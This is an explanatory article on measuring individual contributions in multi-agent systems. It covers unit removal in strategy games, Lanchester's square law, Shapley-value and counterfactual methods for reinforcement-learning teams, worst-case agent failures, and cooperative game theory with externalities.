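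After the researchers balanced the single-type teams, random teams were still unbalanced. Winning teams had started with an average of 1.84 artillery units and 1.32 cavalry units. If the chance of winning changes roughly in proportion to the number of artillery units, swapping a unit of another type for artillery raised that chance by about 9 percentage points. Swapping one for cavalry lowered it by about 11. Balancing with mixed teams brought the average for every type to between 1.56 and 1.62. So a unit's strength in a single-type team did not reliably predict its value in a mixed army, where heavy infantry can absorb attacks while the artillery fires.

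Because the teams are random, victory impact works like an experiment even though no unit is deleted. Every place without artillery goes to another unit, so this is a version of the test where the player spends the archer's price on something else. Victory impact also differs greatly from survival. When Vasyuta and colleagues balanced victory impact directly, all five types came within 0.01 of 1.6, yet only 4% of light infantry survived their battles, compared with 41% of artillery. The fast units reach the enemy first and die there, which gives the artillery time to shoot.

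These numbers apply to one very simple player. Each unit attacks the nearest enemy, or moves towards a place where it can attack next turn. No unit guards the artillery or changes its behaviour when the team has none. A better player might get more out of some unit types than others, which could shift the balance.

*RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models as the players, which makes it easier for both sides to adapt. The models play a miniature version of *Civilization* on a 7-by-7 grid, where an Empire with farmers and soldiers faces Nomads with cavalry. A separate program adjusts 12 numbers, including the units' health, damage and cost, to minimise

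L = |w_E − 0.5| + |w_N − 0.5| + 0.5 × w_D,

where w_E and w_N are the shares of games that the Empire and the Nomads win, and w_D is the share of draws. Three separate runs each found rules under which the two sides won about equally often. A language model can read the new price of a soldier in the rulebook and change its plans without further training. However, the system also gives the models a strategy guide that recommends actions for each situation, so the guide may limit how far they adapt. Equal win rates also do not show which units matter. To measure that, the designers could run the balanced game again and forbid the Empire to produce soldiers.

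### From one unit to a whole technology

Before running any of these tests, the analyst must decide how much to remove at once. Three archers can be as redundant as the two healers were, so removing one may change little. Removing all three ends the army's ranged attack, and an opponent who knows this no longer has to prepare for it. Jaffe's restriction to at most k uses is an intermediate option, and comparing k = 1 with k = 2 measures the value of being able to use a card a second time.

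Technologies are harder to isolate. A player without archery cannot build archers or anything else that depends on it, but can spend the research points on another technology. The technology's score therefore includes the contribution of the units it makes available, and adding it to those units' scores would count that contribution twice. Shared resources such as gold pose a similar problem, because they have no effect until a player turns them into something else.

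Military analysts often work with much larger components. Evensen, Halsør and Bentsen (2022), in *Estimating Relative Combat Effectiveness Using Simulations*, describe wargames at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that compared five fundamentally different structures for the country's land forces. They argue that combat effectiveness exists only in relation to a given task, because one force may do better in one scenario and worse in another. They also warn against relying only on tables of which units killed which, and this applies to the cavalry in Vasyuta and colleagues' simulations. Other analysts assign values to individual weapons. The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (2018) discusses methods that calculate a weapon's value from the losses it can inflict on opposing forces, and cautions that scores from one such system do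 not give valid casualty estimates when combined with curves based on another.

### Five units against four

A simple model of battle shows how strongly the size of the component can affect the result, even when all the units are identical. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published it during the First World War. Every surviving unit can fire at the enemy, so each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. If the sides have A and B equally effective units, then

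dA/dt = −cB and dB/dt = −cA,

where c is the rate at which one unit destroys enemies. Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B makes their right-hand sides equal, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law. When five units fight four, the constant is 25 − 16 = 9, and the larger side has √9 = 3 units left when the smaller side has none.

Let v be the number of survivors, with a minus sign if the enemy wins. Vasyuta and colleagues use the same kind of signed count as an indicator of balance. The enemy always has four units:

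| Own units at the start | v | Gain from the last unit added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | – |
| 1 | −3.87 | 0.13 |
| 2 | −3.46 | 0.41 |
| 3 | −2.65 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

Removing any one of the five units lowers v from 3 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 3, and the effects sum to 15. Removing all five lowers v by only 7, from 3 to −4. Since the units are identical, each has a Shapley value of 1.4, one fifth of that 7. Removing two units lowers v by 5.65, and removing four lowers it by 6.87, about 2.3 times the effect of removing one.

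The timing of the removal also matters. Suppose the analyst waits until only two enemies remain, when the larger side has about 3.6 units. (The model allows fractions, which can be read as averages over many battles.) Deleting one unit then reduces the final number of survivors from 3 to 1.67. This loss of 1.33 is less than half the loss from starting the battle without that unit.

The fifth unit adds more than twenty times as much as the first, because an additional unit destroys enemies sooner and leaves fewer of them to fire at the rest of the army. The interaction is this strong even though the units do not communicate, plan or respond to one another. It disappears if the same units have to fight evenly matched one-on-one duels, which changes only how many of them can fire at once. Five units then beat four with one survivor on average, v rises in equal steps from −4 to 1, and each unit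 is worth exactly 1 by either measure.

Evidence of cooperation therefore requires a comparison with units that follow the same simple firing rule independently. Only survivors beyond that baseline could be due to tactics such as drawing fire away from a damaged unit.

### Removals in published studies of turn-based games

No published study seems to have deleted individual units from a turn-based strategy game such as *Civilization*, Freeciv or *The Battle for Wesnoth* and used the results to divide credit among them, though work on a less prominent game could easily have gone unnoticed. Two studies come close, one by forbidding actions and the other by editing saved games.

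*PokéAI* (2025) tests a language-model agent in the battles of *Pokémon Red*, a turn-based role-playing game. The agent won 80.8% of its battles with every option available, 79.6% when it could not run away, 58.8% when it could not switch to another Pokémon, and 32.6% when its items, five healing potions, were taken away. The game controls the opponents, which do not adapt to the ban, so these results leave out the losses that a human rival could have inflicted by exploiting it. Removing the option to run away barely changed the win rate, but the agent suffered heavier losses against some powerful enemies, which a win rate for single battles does not capture. Because the researchers removed only one option at a time, the results cannot show whether potions and switching can partly substitute for each other.

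The edited games come from research on forecasting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv to create pairs of simulated worlds, with and without an intervention, and asked language models to predict the outcomes. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach further with 475 worlds, each with three to ten competing computer-controlled civilisations. It stopped each game at several points, made an edit such as destroying a city, granting a technology or changing the treasury, and let the game continue. The civilisations kept their usual policies but could respond to the change, so the rest of the game was re-simulated.

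Each edited game had several comparison games. One was an unedited re-run from the same saved game, and another repeated that re-run to check that the replay was reliable. A third contained a placebo, an edit that should have little or no relevant effect. For example, when the main edit destroyed a large city, the placebo destroyed a small one, and when the main edit granted a technology that unlocked a new form of government, the placebo granted a different technology. The same design would help measure units, because it can separate the importance of a particular archer from the general effect of losing any unit.

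Li and colleagues used these games to score predictions and did not calculate what the cities or technologies were worth. Their results do show that a single comparison can be noisy. Any edit can change the order in which the game uses its random numbers, so two versions of a game may diverge for reasons unrelated to the missing city. Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who knew the rules and the complete state of the game would score only about 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the score for predicting no effect and 1 is the score for predicting every effect exactly. To find out what a city or an archer contributes, an analyst would have to run both versions many times and compare the averages.

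## Teams trained by reinforcement learning: predators, apple harvesters and battle squads

The artillery and cavalry in Vasyuta and colleagues' battles followed a fixed rule, so no unit had come to rely on another. Agents trained by reinforcement learning start out acting more or less at random, receive a numerical reward, and gradually shift towards the actions that earned more of it. When several agents train together, each adapts to the others' behaviour and can come to rely on it. They often share a single reward, which measures how well the team did but not how much each agent contributed.

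### Three predators and one prey

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) used Shapley values to divide a team's reward among its agents. In one of its two environments, three predators chase one faster prey. The predators gain reward by catching the prey and lose some by hitting an obstacle or the edge of the screen. Here v(S) is the team's reward when the agents in S follow their trained policies and stand-ins replace the rest.

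To score an agent, the program plays one game with a random coalition that includes it and another with the same coalition minus that agent, then records the difference in reward. The average difference over M repetitions is the agent's estimated Shapley value. This takes 2M games per agent, or 2Mn for a team of n. With five agents and M = 1,000, the calculation took about 10 hours on a six-core desktop processor, or about 3.6 seconds per game.

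Sampling saves few games when teams are small. The researchers also computed the predators' values from all eight coalitions, with 1,000 games for each, which took 8,000 games compared with 6,000 for the sampled version. With 20 agents, using every coalition would take over a billion games, while sampling would take 40,000.

When all three predators had the same speed, the sampled values differed from the full calculation by 5% on average. In a second experiment, with speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the difference was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose value was so close to zero that even a tiny error was a large percentage of it.

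Predators of equal speed contributed unequally. Training had produced a strategy in which some caught the prey more often than others, and the Shapley values ranked them in the same order as their catches. When speeds differed, the fastest predator had both the most catches and the highest Shapley value. This agreement is reassuring, but catches are an imperfect standard because a predator that drives the prey towards a partner may never catch anything. In that case, a good measure of contribution should differ from the catch count.

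### The sixth apple harvester

The other environment, Harvest, is an orchard on a small map that starts with 159 apples. Agents earn reward by collecting apples, but a tree that loses all its apples stops producing new ones, so a greedy group ruins its own supply. Heuillet and colleagues trained six agents there. Five had nearly equal Shapley values, and the sixth scored close to zero. In recordings, that agent wandered without harvesting anything and sometimes lost reward by bumping into the edge of the map.

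Heuillet and colleagues then deleted the sixth agent from the map and ran the trained group again. The group's reward stayed at about 450, and the other agents' scores hardly changed. They concluded that the sixth agent was unproductive and suggested that training only five agents might work equally well and need less computing power.

The first conclusion is well supported, though not by the steady reward alone. The number of apples is limited, so if a productive agent were removed, the others might pick the apples it left behind, and the reward could still stay near 450. Removing one of the five productive agents would have tested this, but the experiment removed only the sixth. The Shapley value provides further evidence because it also covers small coalitions. The sixth agent added almost nothing to these either, although a competent harvester would have had plenty of apples to collect.

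The test does not settle the suggestion about training five agents, because the remaining five learned with the sixth present and did not train again after its removal. They earned 450, so the best possible policies for five agents must earn at least that much, but reinforcement learning does not always find the best policies. Five agents trained from scratch might strip the trees, or they might do better because they have more room. The sixth agent could also have influenced what the others learned, for example by getting in their way often enough to slow the harvest. Removing it after training measures its contribution to the trained team's play but not any contribution to the team's learning.

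A fall in reward would have been harder to interpret, because the remaining agents, like the knight that had always played with a healer, might simply have coped badly with the change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, de Souza and Endler, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In its simulation, drones collect data from sensors on the ground. One policy was trained only in teams of five, and another in teams of one to eight. Neither policy's training included the loss of a drone.

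Both policies then controlled five drones that could fail permanently at any step, with at least one always surviving. As failures became more likely, the success rate of the policy trained with five drones fell sharply. The other policy kept a high success rate even when four of the five drones failed at the start. An analyst who removed drones from the first team would conclude that each was vital, while the same test on the second team would suggest they were dispensable. The task and the drones were identical, so the difference came from the training, although Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy only once and part of the gap could be due to chance.

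The choice of outcome matters here too, because the policy trained with different team sizes nearly always completes the mission, but its speed depends heavily on the number of drones. The table shows the average mission time in seconds when each drone can see up to seven teammates, as in training, and when it can see only the nearest one. A failed mission counts as 500 seconds.

| Drones at the start | Sees up to seven teammates | Sees only the nearest |
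|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118.8 | 118.8 |
| 2 | 148.9 | 147.6 |
| 3 | 84.5 | 47.0 |
| 4 | 37.9 | 36.3 |
| 5 | 46.0 | 30.4 |

In the first column, adding a second or a fifth drone makes the team slower. When each drone sees only its nearest teammate, the fifth drone no longer slows the team, and a team of three finishes in little more than half the time. So the policy apparently handles some information about teammates badly, and an extra drone can slow the team just by being visible.

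### Idle, random and copied stand-ins

Deleting an agent entirely, as in the orchard, is often impossible because many simulators require a fixed number of agents. For the Shapley calculations, Heuillet and colleagues therefore kept the missing agent's body in the game and compared three ways of controlling it:

- Idle: it does nothing.
- Random: it takes random actions.
- Copied: it takes the action of a randomly chosen agent in the coalition, ideally one with the same role.

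Each stand-in changes what the score means. Compared with an idle body, an agent gets credit for everything it does. Compared with a random one, it gets credit only for acting better than chance. A copied action seems to offer a more demanding comparison, but it can be senseless in a different location. If a predator east of the prey moves west to catch it, a stand-in on the prey's western side that copies the move will run away from it. (Bringing in a different trained partner, to find out which conventions a team shares, or a different language model are further options with purposes of their own.)

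In the orchard, replacing idle stand-ins with moving ones changed an agent's score by an average of 73.1 reward units, while the two kinds of moving stand-in differed by only 20.5. The first difference is almost as large as an agent's equal share of the total, which is 75 when 450 is divided among six agents. Heuillet and colleagues attribute it to the damage that moving stand-ins do when they hit the edge of the map or strip a tree. They argue that these losses make the scores too low, and recommend idle stand-ins as the most neutral choice.

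That explanation doesn't fit the way Shapley values add up. Their sum must equal the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up only of stand-ins. The full team earns 450 whatever the stand-in, and a team of idle agents presumably earns nothing. If random agents only did damage, a team of them would earn a negative reward, and the scores would add up to more than 450. Instead the scores were lower, by well over 300 in total. This may be because agents moving at random collect many apples by accident.

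Another possible explanation is that the sampled scores are not quite Shapley values. Heuillet and colleagues describe the sampled coalition only as a random subset. Giving every subset the same chance would produce the Banzhaf value, which does not have to add up to the team's reward. To estimate Shapley values, a program has to pick the coalition's size first, with every size equally likely, and then its members. The comparison with the full calculation covered only the predators, so it does not show which explanation is right for the orchard.

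How well idle stand-ins work also depends on the environment. An agent standing still in the orchard harvests nothing and does little harm, unless it blocks a narrow path. In a battle, an idle soldier still draws fire, as the idle healer did, and this makes the soldier's own actions look less valuable. An idle agent can also mislead its teammates. Two predators that see a third north of the prey may leave that side unguarded, although the third will never move. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, warn that idle agents can still obstruct others and appear in their observations, and that some simulators have no idle action.

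Making an agent idle is therefore a good way to simulate a robot that has stalled in place, but a poor way to simulate one that has left the area. When the simulator allows it, an analyst can run one version with the agent idle and another with it removed, and the difference between the results is the effect of the motionless body.

### From whole games to single moments

Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are averages over many games and cannot explain a particular game or action. Earlier methods for training teams had already scored single actions. Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001, compare the team's performance with its performance when one agent is left out, and train that agent on the difference. COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, compares the expected reward from an agent's action with the average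 over all the actions it could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each. Suppose a soldier shoots with probability 0.8, for an expected team reward of 10, and retreats with probability 0.2, for a reward of 5. The average is 9, so shooting gets a credit of +1 and retreating gets −4. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) uses the same comparison, and *MAGIC* (2026) measures how changing one agent's action would alter its teammates' future states.

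Mahjoub and colleagues adapted difference rewards to examine a trained team. At each step of a game, their program copies the simulator once for each agent. In each copy, that agent does nothing for one step while the others act as planned, and the program records how much the team's immediate reward falls. The agent's score is the average of these drops over all steps. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas computing exact Shapley values for a single step with 20 agents took about two hours.

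In a foraging game and a simulated warehouse, these scores correlated at about 0.98 or higher with Shapley values calculated in the same step-by-step way. Both measures capture only the immediate reward. The warehouse robots earn a reward only when they deliver a shelf, so a robot that pauses one step before delivery appears to lose the whole reward, even though it could deliver the shelf a moment later, and a robot that cleared the way for it earlier gets no credit.

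An agent's average score can be a misleading measure of its importance, as one battle scenario shows. The best known strategy in that scenario requires some of the marines to die early, while a few survive to the end. Mahjoub and colleagues found that in a team that had learned this strategy, the marines that died early had low average scores because they could not earn any further reward. A player who concluded that those marines were unimportant and left them out of the army would be removing part of a winning plan.

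### EMAI: whose actions can be random right now?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed EMAI, a method that scores every agent at every moment and takes later consequences into account. They described it in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in April 2025. The method keeps the trained team unchanged and gives each member a "masking agent", a second program that receives the same observations. At each step the masking agent either lets its partner act normally or replaces the partner's action with a random one.

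The masking agents learn together, also by reinforcement learning, to randomise as many actions as they can while changing the team's total reward as little as possible. If J(π) is the original team's expected reward and J(π_θ) is its reward with the masking agents at work, the main objective is to minimise

|J(π) − J(π_θ)|.

Leaving every action alone would achieve this trivially, so the masking agents also receive a bonus of β for each action they randomise. Suppose the bonus is 0.05, and randomising an action would lower the team's reward by 0.02 for a distant defender and by 0.3 for the player with the ball. The bonus exceeds the loss only for the defender, so only the defender's action is worth randomising. The less likely a masking agent is to randomise its partner's action at a given moment, the more important that partner is at that moment.

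Because the masking agents learn jointly, they can also detect when two agents are substitutes. In the army with two healers, for example, they may leave one healer's actions unchanged and randomise the other's, which gives one a high score and the other a low score even though both are equally useful. The two healers would have equal Shapley values.

Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three battles from the video game *StarCraft II*, two football scenarios and two navigation problems. They compared it with three other methods, which respectively estimate which moments matter to a single agent, use the values that agents learn during training, and use the sensitivity of an agent's decisions. They measured each method's fidelity by randomising the action of the agent it ranked highest at each step, then dividing the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising the action of a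 randomly chosen agent. EMAI's fidelity was 11% to 118% higher than that of the other methods across the seven tasks, and it ranked first in all of them. In a battle of 27 marines against 30, the other methods did about as well as choosing an agent at random, or worse.

This test favours EMAI, which was trained specifically to find agents whose random actions lower the team's reward. Two further tests are fairer to the other methods. In the first, the researchers added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations. In the second, they looked for a similar situation in a high-scoring game and made the agent copy the action recorded there if it differed from its own. The table shows the average change in the team's reward for EMAI and for the best of the three other methods.

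| Task | Noise: best other method | Noise: EMAI | Copied action: best other method | Copied action: EMAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, nine mixed units | −0.25 | −0.68 | +0.37 | +0.75 |
| Battle, 27 marines against 30 | −0.48 | −1.41 | +0.90 | +1.11 |
| Battle, eight marines | −0.53 | −1.43 | +0.71 | +0.92 |
| Football, counter-attack | −3.45 | −4.45 | +0.07 | +1.44 |
| Football, three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | −1.89 | −2.30 | +0.03 | +0.33 |
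| Navigation, spreading out | −18.14 | −23.57 | +10.56 | +12.57 |
| Navigation with communication | −6.24 | −7.18 | +0.24 | +0.72 |

EMAI did best in every row of both tests. The result with copied actions is more impressive because copying improves the team's play instead of disrupting it, although in several tasks EMAI's advantage was small compared with the variation in the results. Of 36 people who watched replays with the important agents marked, 75% thought EMAI's choices matched their intuition better than the other methods' choices.

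In the football counter-attack, EMAI first marks as important the player who carries the ball over a long distance, then the teammate who runs to receive the pass and passes again as a defender approaches, and finally the player who shoots and scores. A whole-game average could give all three similar scores and hide the order in which they mattered. In the battle of 27 marines against 30, EMAI marks the marines on the flanks as important when they move out to surround the enemy, a contribution that a count of hits would miss.

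However, scores for single moments cannot replace whole-game scores. EMAI's scores are based on probabilities of interference, so they don't add up to the team's reward or measure how many goals a player was worth. They also depend on β, since a larger bonus makes it worthwhile to randomise more agents. Shapley values are better for deciding which agents to keep in the team, while EMAI is more useful for finding the turning point of a particular game.

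Neither method shows how an action at one moment affects the result later. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide an action's effect into the part that passes through other agents' reactions and the part that passes through the environment. In one of their simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the chance of success would have been 82%.

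To divide this effect, they consider an intermediate case in which the patient still receives ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then make all the later decisions they would have made after giving the drugs. The chance of success rises from 0 to about 0.37, so the later decisions account for 45.6% of the effect. The other 54.4% comes from the change in the patient's condition. The split depends on the order of the two steps, since the later decisions may work better on a patient who has had the drugs. It also depends on assumptions about chance events that records of past treatments cannot confirm.

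### Groups of agents and worst-case failures

EMAI and earlier methods score each agent separately, but a team that can survive the loss of any one member may still collapse when several fail together. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) look for the group of k agents whose failure would most damage a large team. The paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is probably the most substantial recent extension of this work.

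The researchers train the chosen agents to minimise the team's reward, as if an attacker had taken control of them. This is much harsher than replacing them with idle or random agents. The researchers can also limit the attacker's control to a fraction ε of an agent's behaviour, and the agent follows its original policy the rest of the time. The task is to find both the most damaging group of agents and the most damaging way for it to act.

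There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000, so testing every group is impractical. Li, Mao and colleagues prove that the selection problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They avoid training an attacker for each possible group by estimating the worst-case reward from recordings of normal play. They then select agents one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. In 17 of 18 tasks, the groups they found caused more damage than those chosen by competing methods.

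An agent's vulnerability in this sense can be very different from its contribution. The sixth apple harvester added nothing to its group, so removing it would show no loss. But an attacker who controlled it could make it strip one tree after another, and the worst-case test might rank it among the most dangerous agents. The results also assume that the other agents keep their policies and continue to respond to the average behaviour of the whole group, including the attackers. A team that could recognise and ignore a hijacked member might have different weak points.

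Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, keep every agent but reduce the team's behaviour to a short list of joint actions, such as several agents advancing during a certain interval. The agents then follow only that list. Teams following the list won 93.2% of games, compared with 93.7% for the original policies. This shows that the listed actions are enough to win, but testing whether any one of them is necessary would require removing it. The procedure keeps only actions that a minimum number of agents perform in the same interval. With a minimum of two or more, it would drop a single scout's move even if the team could not win without it.

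## Rivals and allies: separating cooperation from competition

The predators and the marines shared one reward with their teammates, so anything that raised it was good for the whole team. In a game with three or more sides, or a simulation of competing firms, each agent has its own payoff, and one agent's presence can raise some payoffs while lowering others. Suppose that A, B and C play a conquest game with a single winner, and that these are their (invented) chances of winning:

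| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all three | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Without C | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Effect of C's presence | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

C adds 0.1 to A's chances without ever cooperating with A, because C borders B and their wars weaken B. This is an externality, meaning an effect that one agent or alliance has on the payoffs of others outside it. An analyst who scored only A's chances would give C the same +0.1 that a loyal ally might earn. C would look like an enemy if the analyst scored B's chances instead, and irrelevant if the analyst scored the sum of all three agents' chances, which is always 1.

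Removing C cannot show whether it was helping A or just fighting its neighbour, B, because both would produce the same results. Swapping the starting positions of A and B would be more informative. If C attacks whoever is nearest, it will now weaken A, whereas if it is trying to help A, it should keep attacking B, even if it has to march past an easier target.

### When outsiders can form alliances

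Rivals also make it unclear what v(S) means. A's chance of winning "alone" could be any of four numbers:

| What B and C do | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Neither plays | 1 |
| Only B plays | 0.3 |
| Both play, separately | 0.4 |
| Both play, as allies | 0.1 |

In chess, the pieces outside S are off the board. An analyst studying alliances usually wants to know what A can achieve while its rivals are still playing. That depends on whether the rivals cooperate with each other, so a single number v({A}) can't cover both of the last two rows.

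Game theorists use a partition function when a coalition's worth depends on how the other players group together. Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced the function in 1963. It gives the worth v(S, P) of a coalition S when P describes how all the players have divided into coalitions. Three players can divide in five ways and ten players in 115,975, whereas ten players have 1,024 subsets. The analyst also has to decide how allies behave, for example by training them to maximise their joint payoff.

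De Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, separate what a player contributes to a coalition from the externality that follows when the player joins another one. One of their examples involves three players and a public good that any two of them can produce:

| Who works together | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three | 24 in total |
| 1 and 2 | 12 for the pair, 9 for player 3 |
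| 1 and 3 | 13 for the pair, 9 for player 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 14 for the pair, 9 for player 1 |
| Nobody | 0 for each |

Suppose player 1 leaves player 2 and joins player 3. De Clippel and Serrano treat this as two steps. While player 1 is on its own, player 2's payoff is 0, so the old partnership has lost 12, which is player 1's own contribution to it. When player 1 then joins player 3, player 2 enjoys their public good for free and receives 9. An analyst who compared only the start and the end would see a net loss of 3 and badly underestimate player 1's contribution.

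Ignoring the second step gives what de Clippel and Serrano call the externality-free value, which is the Shapley value calculated as if everyone outside S always acted separately. The three players get 7.5, 8 and 8.5. In this game they all gain equally from free-riding, so the externalities cancel out and many other formulas give the same answer. The formulas disagree when only player 1 can free-ride and the others get 0 on their own. The table compares four of them.

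| Treatment of player 1's payoff alone | Worth of player 1 alone | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others act separately (externality-free) | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Average of the two cases | 4.5 | 9 | 7.25 | 7.75 |
| Others are allied | 9 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Myerson's value | 18 | 13.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

*Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, a survey by Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), describes the method behind the average. The method weights each arrangement of the outsiders by a probability. With three players, that probability is one half for each case.

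Roger Myerson's value is the oldest of the four. Myerson (1977), in *Values of games in partition function form*, adapted Shapley's axioms to partition functions. Two of the axioms are symmetry and additivity. The third concerns a "carrier", roughly a group whose members and their arrangement determine the payoff of every coalition, and it requires the members of a carrier to divide the whole proceeds among themselves. For three players, the resulting formula is equivalent to an ordinary Shapley value in which a lone player i has the worth

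w(i) = 2 × v(i, when the others are allied) − v(i, when the others are separate).

Player 1's worth alone is therefore 2 × 9 − 0 = 18, twice the most it can earn by itself. De Clippel and Serrano show that Myerson's value can give odd results. Suppose that all three players together earn 1, that player 1 can earn 1 alone if the others are allied, and that every other coalition earns 0. Myerson's value gives player 1 everything. If player 1 can instead earn 1 alone only when the others are separate, player 1 gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. Macho-Stadler and colleagues trace the problem to the carrier axiom, which treats players 2 and 3 as dummies in the first game even though player 1's payoff depends on whether they unite.

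De Clippel and Serrano propose reporting a range for each player's score. They require that the scores add up to the total, that they not depend on the players' names, and that a player's score never fall when all of that player's effects on coalitions rise. In the game where only player 1 can free-ride, these conditions place player 1's score between 7.5 and 10.5, which excludes Myerson's 13.5. A range seems better suited to simulations than a single score because it shows how much the score depends on assumptions about the outsiders.

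None of these scores predicts which alliances will form. When all three players can free-ride, full cooperation produces the largest total, 24, but a player who stays out gets 9, more than any player's share of that total. In a version De Clippel and Serrano consider, the players announce their coalitions in turn. The first player stays alone, the other two pair up, and the total falls to between 21 and 23. If free-riding earns nothing, all three work together. An analyst who forces agents into every possible alliance to fill in a partition function may therefore spend much of the effort on alliances the agents would never form.

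### Scoring a coalition by its threats

John Harsanyi suggested a different approach in 1963, which avoids choosing among partitions by assuming that everyone outside a coalition unites against it. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, supplied axioms for it and a much simpler formula. They define the threat power of a coalition S as

δ(S) = max min [ total payoff of S − total payoff of everyone else ],

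where S chooses its joint strategy to make the difference as large as possible and the others choose theirs to make it as small as possible. A player's value is an average of the threat powers of the coalitions it belongs to. The analyst first averages over coalitions of each size and then averages those results.

In the conquest game, assume that A can secure a 0.1 chance of winning against the other two combined, B can secure 0.3 and C 0.05. A's threat power is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 alone, 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 with B, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 with C, and 1 with both. The averages for coalitions of one, two and three players are −0.8, 0.65 and 1, so A's value is their mean, about 0.28. The same calculation gives B 0.48 and C 0.23.

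These values rank the players differently from the games, in which A and B each won 40% of the time. B has the strongest position, but its wars with C prevent it from using that strength, and A wins more often than its own position would justify. The values measure each player's strength independently of who is fighting whom, which removing C did not do.

Scoring the difference between the two sides' payoffs also accounts for what a player would lose by carrying out a threat. Shapley's original approach, which values a coalition at the payoff it can guarantee itself, does not. Kalai and Kalai (2010) show this in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* with an example in which two players normally receive 1 each, but the first can reduce the second's payoff to 0. If the first player loses nothing by doing so, both approaches give the first player 1.5 and the second 0.5, because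 the second would give up some of its payoff to avoid the threat. If carrying out the threat would leave the first player with −100, Shapley's original approach still gives 1.5 and 0.5, but scoring the difference gives each player 1.

A player's value in this sense differs from the effect of removing it. Kohlberg and Neyman describe a game in which players 1 and 2 each choose between two options and player 3 has no choices. If players 1 and 2 both choose their first option, all three players get 2. If both choose the second, all three get 1, and if they choose differently, everyone gets 0. The values are about 2.22 for each of the first two players and 1.56 for the third. Removing player 3 doesn't reduce what the other two can produce together, since their best joint choice still earns them 2 each. Their values fall to 2 only because they lose the payments of about 0.22 each that player 3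 would have made to stop them from choosing badly.

Such payments make sense among firms or states that can strike deals, but most agents in a simulation cannot make them. The assumption that all outsiders unite can also be far too pessimistic when many agents ignore one another. Testing it takes a lot of computation, because the analyst has to find the best strategies for both sides of every possible division, much as Li, Mao and colleagues had to search for the most damaging behaviour of a hijacked group.

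### Splitting a two-player game in two

With only two players, there are no outside alliances to consider, and the payoffs can be split exactly. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write the payoffs a and b of any outcome as the sum of a common-interest part and a zero-sum part. In the common-interest part, both players receive (a + b)/2. In the zero-sum part, the first player receives (a − b)/2 and the second loses the same amount.

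The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Each player either cooperates or defects, and defecting is always better for the player who does it:

| Choices | Payoffs | Common part, for each | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only the second defects | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| Only the first defects | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

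If the second player cooperates, the first can raise its own payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. It gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part and loses 0.5 in the common part. The second player loses both amounts, 3 in total. If the second player defects, the first still gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part by defecting too, but loses 1.5 in the common part, for a net gain of 1. Both players therefore defect and end up with 1 each.

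At that point the zero-sum part is 0, so an analyst who split only the final payoffs would find no competition effect, meaning no gain to one side at the other's expense. Yet pursuing such gains left each player 2 worse off. To see this, the analyst needs the payoffs of outcomes that did not happen, which in a simulation means running it again with different choices.

The same game gives another reason not to use an interaction term as a measure of cooperation. If each player's decision to cooperate is a component, the joint payoff is 2 when neither cooperates, 5 when one does and 6 when both do. The interaction is 6 − 5 − 5 + 2 = −2, although mutual cooperation produces the highest joint payoff. The term is negative because the first player to cooperate adds 3 and the second adds only 1. The change in the joint payoff from 2 to 6 is a better measure of the effect of cooperation.

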